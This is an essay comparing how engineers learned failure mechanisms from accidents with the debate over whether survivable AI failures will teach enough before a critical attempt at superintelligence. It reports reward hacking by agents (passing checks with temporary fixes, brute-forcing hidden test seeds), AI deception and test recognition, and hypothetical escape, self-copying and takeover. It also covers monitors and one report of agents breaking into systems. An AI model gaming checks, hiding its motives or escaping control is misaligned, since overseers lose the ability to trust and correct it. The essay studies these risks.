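# Learning failure mechanisms from accidents: boilers, metal fatigue and the case of advanced AI

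## What a failure mechanism is, and how accidents have led engineers to one

Failure analysis is the branch of engineering that studies why things break. Much of its knowledge comes from disasters. Boilers burst, axles snapped and aircraft broke up in the air before anyone could explain why. Over many decades, engineers studied the wreckage, identified the processes responsible and developed rules to keep them in check. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) expect advanced AI systems to become safe in much the same way. Others think this approach depends on conditions that will not hold for advanced AI.

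### Modes and mechanisms

If you bend a steel paper clip back and forth, the wire eventually snaps. The break is the *failure mode*, the way the thing fails as seen from outside. The *failure mechanism* is the process inside the metal that produced the break. Rausand, in a set of teaching slides on reliability called *Failures and Failure Classification*, defines modes in terms of function. A pump that has to deliver 100 to 110 litres a minute can fail by delivering nothing, too little, too much or an unsteady flow, and each of these is a mode. Corrosion is not a mode, although some data sources list it as one, because it is a process rather than a loss of function.

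Engineers don't always separate modes from mechanisms this way. ASM International (2026), a society of materials engineers, counts fatigue and corrosion among twelve primary failure modes. Rausand's usage is better for comparing metal with software because it separates what people saw from what caused it. One mode can have many mechanisms. For example, a clip also ends up in two pieces if someone pulls it apart or if it rusts through. Electropedia's *failure mechanism* (2015), a since-retired entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, allows for physical, chemical and logical processes, so it can include failures in computer programs.

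*Paper Clip Experiment* (Stoebe, 2007) gives the usual classroom account of what happens inside the wire. Each bend adds defects to the metal, which gets harder and stronger, though students tend to assume it gets weaker. Then cracks form and the wire breaks. Stoebe calls this fatigue. Metal fatigue is cracking under repeated loads, each too small to break the part by itself. Clips with serrations break sooner because the notches give cracks a place to start. A local rise in stress at a notch, hole or corner is called a *stress concentration*.

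A mechanism counts as *characterised* once people can reproduce it on purpose, predict it in advance and guard against it with a design or inspection rule. The paper clip gets surprisingly far on this test. For ReliaWiki's *Paper Clip Example*, testers bent six clips through 180 degrees at a time, and the clips lasted between 4 and 8 cycles, 5.5 on average. Six more, bent through 90 degrees, lasted between 16 and 23, with an average of 19.5. Suppose that life depends on angle by an inverse power law,

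N = A / θⁿ

where N is the number of cycles to failure, θ the angle of the bend, and A and n are constants that the tester works out from the data. Halving the angle multiplied the average life by about 3.55, which makes n roughly 1.8. Halving it again, to 45 degrees, should then give about 3.55 × 19.5, or 69 cycles. ReliaWiki's own statistical fit, which also takes account of the scatter between clips, gave 71. Six clips bent through 45 degrees lasted between 58 and 86 cycles, and their average was 70. Anyone who needs a wire of this sort to survive fifty bends now has a rule: keep the angle to 45 degrees, and change the wire at fifty.

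But engineers disagree about the mechanism. In *So just like bending a paper clip?*, Ritchie and Iwand (2024) set out to refute the idea that a bent clip fails by fatigue. They broke clips by bending and by twisting, and found signs of cold working (hardening by deformation) followed by ductile overload, in which metal stretches and tears because the load exceeds its strength. A formula can be accurate across the range tested even if engineers have the mechanism wrong. So if Ritchie and Iwand are right, the good prediction at 45 degrees lends little support to a prediction about a wire that bends back and forth by a fraction of a degree a million times, where true fatigue may take over.

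### From accident to design rule

The route from disaster to safety ideally has six steps: an accident, preserved evidence, a reconstruction of events, an experiment that reproduces the failure, a quantitative law, and a code of rules backed by inspection. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013), a history of pressure vessels, describes a case that includes several of them. On 6 May 1966, a steam drum broke open at Cockenzie power station in Scotland during the last of seven pressure tests. The drum was a steel cylinder that weighed 164 tonnes and had walls 14 centimetres thick.

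After an accident, there must still be people who can learn from it and want to. At Cockenzie, the engineers had filled the drum with cold water, which barely compresses, so the pressure collapsed as soon as the steel parted. A piece about five metres long fell away and the water drenched and frightened the workers below, but nobody was seriously hurt. If the drum had held steam, the same crack would have sent large pieces flying. People can also fail to learn because they put an accident down to fate, as many did with nineteenth-century boiler explosions, or because they don't notice that anything has failed. Rausand points out that a fault in a dormant function, such as a safety system, can stay hidden until that function is needed.

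Investigators next need evidence, which they can destroy themselves. *Failure Analysis*, an overview from the electrical engineers' association IEEE, puts visual inspection and X-rays before any cutting, because a cut sample cannot be restored. Fire, water and salvage crews also damage evidence. The Cockenzie drum broke without an explosion, and the broken surface survived for examination. Part of it was dark with tarnish. Hot steel discolours where air reaches it, so the crack must have been open during at least part of the drum's heat treatment at the factory, long before the test that broke it.

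Investigators reconstruct the course of events from such clues. The Cockenzie crack was 33 centimetres long and 9 centimetres deep, and it lay beside a nozzle that the makers had cut out and replaced. Inspectors had checked the new welds and reported no defects. The drum had survived four earlier tests at a slightly higher pressure than the one that broke it. The investigators could date the crack but never settled what had started it. Their best suggestion was uneven expansion during heat treatment.

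Reconstructions go wrong when several explanations fit the same debris. After the steamboat Sultana blew up in 1865, as Thomson recounts, the official inquiry blamed a poor repair, low water and water sloshing in the boilers, while others suspected a bomb disguised as coal. Reconstructions also go wrong when investigators stop at the trigger. Rausand distinguishes the trigger, which sets off a failure, from the root cause, which, if corrected, would prevent a repeat. The trigger at Cockenzie was rising water pressure, and an inquiry that stopped there would have taught the builders nothing about how to keep the next drum from failing.

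An experiment can decide between competing explanations of a failure. According to a note in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary page, investigators can verify the cause of a systematic failure by deliberately applying the same conditions to reproduce it. But a test can reproduce the failure mode through a different mechanism, as when someone snaps a wire with pliers. This mistake is harder to notice when testers raise the load to get results sooner, because the heavier load may cause failure by a different process. Ritchie and Iwand make roughly this point about the paper clip.

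Once engineers know that a failure can happen, a law lets them calculate the crack size or number of cycles at which it will. Early attempts to calculate the strength of metals from the forces between atoms gave answers that were far too high, because real metal is full of small defects that largely determine when it breaks. A. A. Griffith, an engineer at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, asked instead how much energy a crack needs to spread, and in 1921 he published a way to calculate the size at which a crack suddenly runs through brittle material. Thomson adds that many decades passed before engineers used the result widely.

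Last comes the code. For a vessel that must never burst, such as the one around a nuclear reactor, Thomson lists three things that the operator has to be able to show. Inspection will have found every crack above a certain size, *d*. The smallest crack that could break the vessel, *c*, is a good deal bigger than *d*. And a crack that the inspectors missed cannot grow to *c* during the vessel's working life. If *g* is the most that such a crack could grow in that time, the rule comes down to

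d + g < c

with some margin to spare. Each letter stands for a separate body of work: trials of inspection methods for *d*, experiments on crack growth for *g*, fracture theory for *c*. A mistake in any one of them spoils the sum. The makers of the Cockenzie drum had followed the British standard of the day, and independent inspectors had gone over it with ultrasound and magnetic particles, which means that in practice *d* was larger than anybody believed.

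The steps do not always come in this order. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its first boiler code in 1914, seven years before Griffith's paper, and drew its limits on pressure and rivet spacing from experience. Such rules can save many lives before anyone understands the mechanism, but they are harder to trust once designers move beyond the conditions that experience covers.

### Trained systems, agents and alignment

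A boiler designer chooses every plate and rivet, but developers train a modern AI model rather than designing it part by part. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), they start with a network of simple connected units and show it billions or trillions of examples. Whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights. Later stages refine the model, including reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The finished model is a very large collection of numbers. It has no readable line forbidding it to delete a customer's files, so if it deletes them, an engineer has no such line to check or correct. The report says the inner workings of models are still poorly understood. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on pre-release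 tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

Many of these models now work as *agents*, which use tools such as a web browser or command line to act over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. An agent's mistakes can therefore change things in the world, and people have less chance to step in before harm is done. The stored record of an agent's inputs, written reasoning and actions is its *transcript*, which investigators study much as a metallurgist studies a fracture surface.

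*Alignment* means getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. It is separate from skill, since a very capable system may pursue the wrong goal. Two ideas come up often in discussions of how alignment fails.

One is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend, such as cheating the grader. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of how reliably agents repair faults, the clearest examples are agents that made a temporary recovery instead of a lasting fix because the recovery would pass the checks. How often reward hacking happens depends heavily on the setting. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, found attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) across fourteen models. One model tried and failed to recover by brute force the secret numbers that generated the hidden tests. Training also seems to matter. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey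 of problems in AI testing, cites a benchmark on which the model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey treats that comparison as suggestive only, and warns against pooling rates from tests that count different things.

By Rausand's standard, reward hacking is closer to a failure mode than to a failure mechanism, because the name describes what an observer finds. A gap between the score and what the designers intended is part of the explanation, but an engineer cannot use it to predict which runs will go wrong.

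The other idea is *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives an example in the discussion of *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at almost all mental work). Engineers might build a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track. The same car might work 10% of the time, or never, when driven fast in cold rain. More laps indoors would not reveal this, so somebody has to understand the car well enough to work out what rain will do to it. The move from 90-degree to 45-degree bends was also a distribution shift, but a mild one, and the power law still held.

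### Does advanced AI offer the same conditions?

Learning a failure mechanism from accidents requires failures that people survive, that recur and that can be studied. Paper clips are plentiful, and the failure at Cockenzie destroyed a drum but killed no one. Today's AI systems fail often, and people nearly always survive. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting incident reports does not in itself enable anyone to learn from them, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as still in its infancy. At some point people may make a *first critical try*, the first use of an AI system, not yet built, that could cause a disaster from which they could not recover. The harder question is whether the failures before then will have been numerous enough, and similar enough, for people to learn what they need to know.

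In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humanity gets only one real attempt at superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that no amount of practice on weaker systems changes this. In a passage that a reader quotes beneath the essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects people to learn a great deal from experiments and trial and error before any such attempt. Byrnes holds that engineers must understand a superintelligent system deeply before they release it, because an accident would come too late to teach them. Safety engineers who use systems-theoretic process analysis, which Bengio and colleagues define in their glossary, look for the causes of accidents in the interactions between parts, people and surroundings as well as in component failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that people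 can learn a good deal from AI failures, provided that governments require companies to keep the relevant logs and share them with capable investigators.

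## The case that survivable AI failures will teach enough

Most people who expect AI safety to grow out of experience do not think the danger is small. Christiano (2022) began *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* with a long list of points on which he agreed with Yudkowsky. He thought there was a good chance that AI systems would irreversibly disempower humanity, and in the discussion that followed he put the risk of losing control this way nearer to 20% than to 99.99%. He also granted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could learn a lot beforehand.

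This view combines three claims that people often treat as one: dangerous kinds of failure will come early, in weaker systems; people will survive them; and the lessons will carry over to stronger systems. All three held at Cockenzie, because a cold-water test exposed a crack that would also have burst the drum in service. But people can draw the wrong lesson from an early, survivable failure, just as an engineer would learn little about driving in rain from a car's skids on a dry indoor track.

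### Failures that come early

Christiano and Sam Marks, who was a mathematics graduate student in 2022, both rely on early failures. Deception is hard to fit into this argument because a system that deceives its developers well leaves no visible failure to study. Yudkowsky had argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that many problems would stay hidden for similar reasons. Christiano answered that researchers can study deception itself in advance. Marks added that systems may start to deceive before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to iterate. For example, a system that deceives badly might write one thing in its reasoning and another in its answer, and anyone with the transcript could compare the two.

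Christiano thinks training works against a system that hides its abilities and waits. Developers constantly train models to do impressive things, and the training algorithm removes whatever lowers the score, including any tendency to hide abilities. So he expects developers to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can build dangerous nanotechnology.

That argument is stronger for abilities than for motives. Christiano himself accepts that, past some level of capability, AIs with very different motives would all do well in training, because doing well lets them keep their influence. Developers could then no longer infer much about a system's motives from a good score. So the argument works for motives only if deceptive behaviour appears before that point, while it is still clumsy.

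Somebody also has to act on an early failure. Christiano argues that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to solve it until too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but barely changes the scientific one. In 2022 Marks was more hopeful about commercial pressure, arguing that nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. They may both be right about different faults, since customers will complain about a grid that trips every week but not about a fault that stays dormant until the system has far more power than it has now.

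### Failures that people survive

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that the first critical try comes when AIs first gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Before then, people might catch AIs attempting a takeover and learn from it.

Suppose one AI agent escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and a second agent later does the same in another. People may have regained full control before the second escape if it comes six months after the first, but they may not have if it comes only a few days later. People can therefore make such failures more survivable by strengthening defences and keeping power spread out. Carlsmith thinks it is plausible that no single AI will ever be able to take over the world, and that this is worth working towards.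 He is less hopeful about keeping groups of AIs from gaining that ability together, since people may need some powerful AIs to restrain others.

The case made by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor depends mostly on AI failures being survivable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025, they distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adoption, which is slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange buildings and work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, an AI system will have to prove itself in lesser jobs before an organisation gives it a consequential one, and a system that takes its instructions absurdly literally will fail in those lesser jobs. They recommend a policy of resilience, with many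 separate defences and the capacity to recover, rather than relying entirely on keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands.

Later in 2025, they acknowledged limits to the argument in a joint article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both groups agreed that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. Slow adoption also offers less protection inside an AI company, which can use a new model for its own research before any customer or regulator has seen it.

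### Lessons that carry over

People do sometimes get complex things right the first time. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, which he attributes to engineers' earlier work in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to the real thing. He leaves open whether AI offers such settings. He worries in particular that AIs may actively work against people's attempts to learn about their motives.

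Christiano goes further, arguing that current methods don't require a "drastic" distribution shift from low intelligence to high, because developers keep training as ability gradually rises. Each new model would then be a small step from one that people already know. Byrnes replies, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, that small steps don't help if the danger has a threshold. For example, people who fear that a bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere would learn little from first testing one a tenth as large.

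The Wright brothers learned by trial and error, but few of their trials were dangerous. Otto Lilienthal had made many successful glider flights before he lost control of his glider, fell and broke his neck. The Wrights decided that control was the main problem and worked on it for years before they fitted an engine. They sometimes flew a glider as a kite from the ground, so that a crash would do little damage. When they went up themselves, they stayed fairly low, over the soft sand at Kitty Hawk. The published aerodynamic tables turned out to be wrong, so they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. Samuel Langley had a head start and more money, but he put power ahead of control, and his last machine crashed into the water.

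This seems to support Christiano. The Wrights had no adequate theory, and they learned mostly from failures they could survive. Even so, Orville later crashed during a demonstration, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, and it took decades more for airlines to reach their modern safety record.

Opponents cite the same history because the Wrights solved most of the control problem before they flew a powered aeroplane, knowing that it would be too dangerous to learn control in powered flight. A company that releases a powerful system and hopes to steer it afterwards looks more like Langley. It is also unclear what could serve as a wind tunnel for AI. A model wing obeys the same physics as a full-sized wing, and being tested does not change how it behaves. An AI system might recognise a test and behave accordingly. Many such systems might even behave safely until they were in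 use everywhere, and then all deliberately cause harm.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI relies instead on lessons carried over from other professions to AI. In 2021 he wrote that AI would "get there" by adopting the safety practices common in other fields of engineering, and he called the wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he asked for a specification, hundreds of pages long, with particular behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use. With this approach, engineers can provoke failures in tests rather than wait for accidents, but they need to know what counts as a failure, and their tests have to resemble real use.

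Byrnes, who spent about six years at a firm that built such things as submarine missile guidance, thinks this fails at the specification. His colleagues could say exactly what a sensor had to measure, how often and with how much noise. Nobody can write the equivalent for an AI that founds and runs a company, since much of its value would lie in doing things that no one has thought of yet. But he concedes that a part his colleagues built for the Parker Solar Probe worked on its first real outing, although they could not test it inside the Sun's corona. He regards the practices behind that success as the bare minimum for AGI, and he doubts that AI companies can follow them or want to.

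A reader with a background in large computer systems offered a partial way round this. If 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre are aligned, the task starts to resemble building a reliable system from unreliable parts, which engineers know something about. If three monitors each miss one bad action in a hundred, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same action only once in a million. But three copies of one model may well miss the same actions, in which case the second and third add very little.

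### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's strategy of iterative deployment depends on all three claims. The strategy is to release increasingly capable systems in steps and correct the faults that appear in use. It works only if the faults show up in time, do limited damage and resemble the faults of the next system.

OpenAI has attached a condition to the policy since at least 2023, when its *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the company would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. By March 2025 it had set out a fuller rationale in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which promised to treat safety as a science that learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". According to a passage that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company had once pictured AGI as a single moment of transformation,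 which people could only practise for. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in which the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that this tips the company towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, draws the opposite conclusion to OpenAI's from the same uncertainty, arguing that a decent chance of extinction is a reason to wait.

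The policy has become more cautious in its details. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not covered, and the company paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that watches a whole run instead of single actions. When it replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It also found that better results on the new tests correlated with safer behaviour in use.

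This is reasonably good evidence that lessons carry over from a model to its repaired version doing similar work, but much weaker evidence that they carry over to a model at a very different level of ability. OpenAI itself warns that the failures its tests miss may have more serious consequences as tasks grow longer and more complex.

In November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the policy at the DealBook summit after the company's agents had broken into government systems and those of other companies. He called these incidents lessons and said that contact with reality was the only way anyone knew to make the technology safe, according to a Chinese report of New York Times coverage, 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). Twelve days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal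 would require safeguards before each step up in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). That makes the policy depend even more on lessons carrying over, because a developer would have to know what to guard against before the stronger system has had a chance to fail.

### The exchange of 2026

The older arguments came up again in the comments on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. A reader collected statements that Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith had made between 2022 and 2024 and accused the three of attacking a straw man. According to the reader, Yudkowsky had never said that people would learn nothing before the critical try, only that they would not learn enough.

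Marks replied by restating his view that each level of AI capability carries some probability of a catastrophe from which people cannot recover. There will therefore be critical tries, but preparation with weaker AIs can lower that probability substantially. This preparation includes studying the weaker systems, hardening the world against attack, and getting as much useful work as possible from those systems, including safety research. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones in the respects that matter. In his view, the sequence of increasingly capable AIs ends either in catastrophe or with AIs that can properly handle whatever comes next.

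Marks gave no figures, but made-up ones show how much is at stake. If there are *n* levels, and each independently carries a probability *p* of catastrophe, the chance of getting through them all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With ten levels and a 5% risk of disaster at each, the chance of getting through all of them safely is about 60%. If preparation cuts the risk at each level to 1%, that chance rises to about 90%. Another participant used the same arithmetic to argue for pessimism, since two independent tries with a one-in-three chance of failure each make disaster more likely than not.

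Marks agreed with a third participant that the remaining disagreement is quantitative. Yudkowsky thinks the jump from AIs that cannot kill everyone to AIs that can is far too large for the lessons to carry over. Marks thinks preparation can improve the odds a lot. Neither gave a number for how much would carry over.

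## The case that the decisive AI failure leaves no second attempt

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (4 May 2026), Yudkowsky explains why he expects too little of what is learned from weak AIs to carry over to strong ones. Any theory of how to survive an AI that could kill everybody has to rest on experiments that did not kill everybody. The AIs in those experiments were too weak to do it, and an AI that reasons correctly will know this about itself. So the tests differ from real use in the respect that the theory is about.

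He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower is no cleverer the second time, but can tell which sum is worth stealing.

Yudkowsky says he never proposed to work everything out from pure theory, but he doubts that people would learn enough from weak systems. He also thinks it does little good that most mistakes along the way are harmless. A start-up can redesign its shoe many times, but running out of money usually ends the company.

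One reader asked whether this makes every extinction risk a one-shot problem. Another answered that a try is critical when it is likely to prevent further tries. An asteroid mostly sets a deadline, so if there is time for three missions, engineers can learn from the first two. But a superintelligence might kill the people who would have built the next one.

### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

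Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976, and engineers could change its software by radio. By January 1982, three of its four batteries had lost much of their capacity, according to Mudgway's *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (1983). After a review that August, the engineers added a new charging routine to the command sequences they sent the lander. They heard nothing more after one of these sequences in November. According to Yudkowsky, the new battery software overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA blames a faulty command from Earth. On either account, the engineers' own transmission disabled the radio link, which was their only means of repairing the lander. In April 1983, after months of failed commands, JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) described one last hope, that an internal program might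 make the lander transmit unprompted in May.

By then the lander had outlived its main mission by six years, and a reader pointed out that a test on a replica might have caught the error. But Mudgway reports that one of the lander's two receivers had already failed and the other worked only through the steerable antenna, so every command depended on the pointing program. The mission had been running without a backup for some time before the error.

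Mars Observer left Earth in September 1992 and cost $813 million. On 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, it began to pressurise its fuel tanks. Its transmitter was off to protect the tubes from shock and should have been back on within 14 minutes, but the signal never returned. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) had no wreckage and no data from the crucial minutes. It drew up about 60 scenarios and discarded those that could not have silenced the craft quickly and permanently, or that were unrelated to the pressurisation. The most probable cause was that oxidiser had seeped through one-way valves during the eleven-month flight and then met fuel in the tubing. The board considered this supported but not proven.

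For Yudkowsky, the case shows how little it can help to know the physics. NASA understood the chemicals, had flown earlier probes and could test parts in vacuum chambers, but no test on the ground faithfully reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. (He places the explosion at an engine restart, although the engine was not due to fire for another 68 hours.)

The history of the valves supports his argument better than his own account does. According to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), managers first planned to pressurise Mars Observer's tanks five days after launch. In February 1992 they postponed this until the craft neared Mars, because they had heard that early pressurisation had caused trouble on other spacecraft. Valves intended to hold for five days near Earth now had to hold for eleven months as the craft travelled somewhere much colder. The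 change managers made after learning from others' failures probably destroyed the spacecraft.

The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board criticised the project for relying too heavily on hardware from fundamentally different missions. Someone could have checked before launch what the valves were designed for. After the loss, laboratories measured how fast the oxidiser passed through the valves and deliberately mixed it with fuel, so people could study part of the mechanism on the ground once they knew where to look. NASA survived the loss of its only Mars Observer and was able to write a design rule, published in *Isolate the Propulsion Pressurization System from the Propellant Tanks* (1996).

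Yudkowsky's third case, the Maginot Line, had higher stakes. France began building this chain of border forts in 1929. Its commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell. Yudkowsky draws two lessons. The first is that experience of the previous war had made the generals confident in false beliefs. The second is that it didn't help France that the invasion arrived gradually, one unit after another, because there was no time to rebuild a line of forts between the arrival of the first division and the second.

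Several readers objected to the history. One of them, relying on the historian Bret Devereaux, wrote that the line was meant to push any attack north into the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it, and that it succeeded. The army in the field failed instead, when the Germans broke through the Ardennes and encircled it. The reader also argued that French planners wanted a single decisive battle rather than another long war of attrition, and that France suffered less than half as many casualties as in the First World War.

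None of this gave France another attempt, so Yudkowsky's main point stands. But some French war games had suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes, and the high command disregarded them, which is a different problem from having no relevant test.

Another reader proposed describing these failures in terms of control theory, where a system is lost when it goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. Viking 1's operators lost the means to correct it. On Mars Observer, no sensor showed the leak. France misjudged both how fast the Germans would move and how fast it could respond. This description is more useful than counting attempts because people can also try to estimate how fast an AI would go off course and how fast they could correct it. The difficulty is that an AI, unlike a leaking valve, might hide its course or interfere with whoever is correcting it.

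### Engineering that works the first time

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* draws on engineering that succeeds. Byrnes describes how his former colleagues could trust a device that they had never tried in its real surroundings. They had an exact specification and a model that linked the tolerances of single components to the performance of the whole, and the model strongly predicted that the device would work. Then they shook it, spun it, heated it, froze it and exposed it to radiation. They wanted more than a pass from these tests. Each one produced many measurements, and a mismatch with the model would reveal something that the model had left out.

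AI has no such model, and nobody can write out in advance what an AI that founds companies should do. The specification might need to cover only what the AI must never do. One reader recommended the methods of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which engineers specify the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that allow them. If lightning would wreck a device, for example, the design has to keep the device from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Byrnes doubts that prohibitions avoid the problem, because an AI that follows only the letter of a list will find loopholes however long the list is, while one that reliably follows the spirit would need only the entry "Don't do bad things". In both cases the engineer needs a model that predicts how the AI will treat its instructions.

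That conclusion is a little hasty, since a detailed list can also make the spirit clearer. AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, as another reader observed, and today's models seem to follow them fairly well. Byrnes argued that such reliability will not extend to unfamiliar settings, citing the fact that, despite years of work, nobody had made a model that users could not trick into breaking its rules.

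*Irretrievability* adds that good engineers begin by turning down impossible jobs. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that safely stops ageing would refuse, because no science yet describes what such a virus would look like. NASA's checks help to make a sound design work in practice, but they cannot produce one. Yudkowsky thinks people understand ageing much better than they understand what goes on inside a language model.

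Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has said that if training away easily detectable bad behaviour is enough, aligning AI is about as hard as building a steam engine, and people are capable of it. But even a problem of that difficulty is dangerous if the first mistake is fatal. An engineer building the first steam-powered vehicle in 1765 could have studied steam pumps, which had been around for more than sixty years, but no steam pump had ever needed brakes. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, left out the brakes and allegedly drove it into a wall.

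An AI developer could be in the same position after aligning a model just below the dangerous level. The methods might fail on the next model for a reason that a week of tinkering would fix, but the developer might not have that week. The real builders of steam engines could try again after failures, though a great many boilers burst in the process.

The thought experiment assumes that failure is fatal, so it cannot show that an AI failure would be. It does show that a problem's difficulty is separate from the number of attempts people get at it. It also slightly understates what the builder could have known. Anyone who had taken a loaded cart down a hill could have asked about brakes, and AI developers can likewise draw on more than their last model.

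### Warnings without a theory

A weaker AI might at least give warning of what a stronger one would do. *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds with the example of the *Titan*, a submersible in which OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Sensors on its carbon-fibre hull measured strain and listened for cracking, and the company presented them as a safeguard. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the readings showed a permanent change in the hull's strain. Nobody at OceanGate treated it as an emergency. A few more deep dives went well, but in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard.

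The sensors had worked, but the company had no theory of which readings meant danger. The supplement describes a similar problem with AI. In laboratory experiments, researchers can sometimes induce current models to try to kill their operators, but they cannot tell how much of this is strategy and how much is role play, so an optimist can dismiss almost any result. After the implosion, experts could at least examine the wreckage and settle the cause. According to the supplement, even if people could go back to the week before an AI catastrophe, they would still not know what the AI had been thinking.

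The *Titan* is an awkward example of failure through ignorance, though. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that repeated pressure could damage the hull and that it could fail within milliseconds, too fast for monitoring to help. The company fired him, and two months later outside experts also warned the company. None of them had a complete theory of carbon-fibre hulls, but they knew enough to say the dives should stop. People may likewise learn enough to halt an AI project well before they know enough to make it safe.

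### How often one-shot attempts succeed

As Ryan Greenblatt objected in the comments, *Irretrievability* does not establish how much would carry over from testable AIs to superintelligence. Yudkowsky considers it obvious that this step is much bigger than the one from NASA's test chambers to space. Even if he is right, the comparison does not show whether a particular safety method would still work after the larger step.

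Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, treated both "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit is a first try in a strong sense, while a capsule identical to ten that have flown safely, but with different astronauts, hardly counts as one. He put AI near the strong end, partly because a model may recognise a test. This is like a spacecraft whose software contains a variable set to 1 in every test and to 0 only with astronauts aboard, when engineers cannot read the code to see what the variable does. More realistic tests would make an attempt less of a first, and layers of monitoring would make it less critical. He put the chance of failure under the AI companies' current plans at 80% or 90%, but had no formal way of calculating it.

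Spaceflight gives a mixed picture of first attempts. A former aerospace engineer reported that until about 2009 roughly half of all cubesats, small satellites built from standard parts, were dead on arrival or failed within days. The other half survived, many of them student projects. The same engineer estimated that a clever, well-funded team with no sense of what could go wrong would have about a 0.3% chance of landing a probe on the Moon or Mars, which is a harder task.

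Byrnes pointed out that wars are one-shot for both sides and that one side often wins, because an army only has to blunder less than its enemy. Germany's plan for getting past the Maginot Line had no second attempt, and it worked. Byrnes thinks the danger in AI comes from two further things, the gap between safe tests and real use and the difficulty of the task. He largely shares Yudkowsky's opinion of how difficult the task is, but he thinks the essay hardly discusses that difficulty.

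If having only one attempt is such a handicap, it should also hinder an AI that tries to seize power. Some readers replied that a superintelligence would outclass people so far that the handicap would hardly matter, as when an adult plays a single game of chess against a baby. That is less convincing for the first AI with a real chance of success, which would have no experience of how a whole society reacts. But people could lose even if the AI's plan failed, for example if it released a lethal virus and then could not keep itself running. Byrnes also doubts that a failed attempt would lead to lasting protection against the next. And an AI that understood the risk of having a single attempt would have a reason to wait until its chances improved, so people would not get the early, clumsy failure they had hoped to learn from.

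## Two doubts about the comparison: waiting for accidents and looking for single mechanisms

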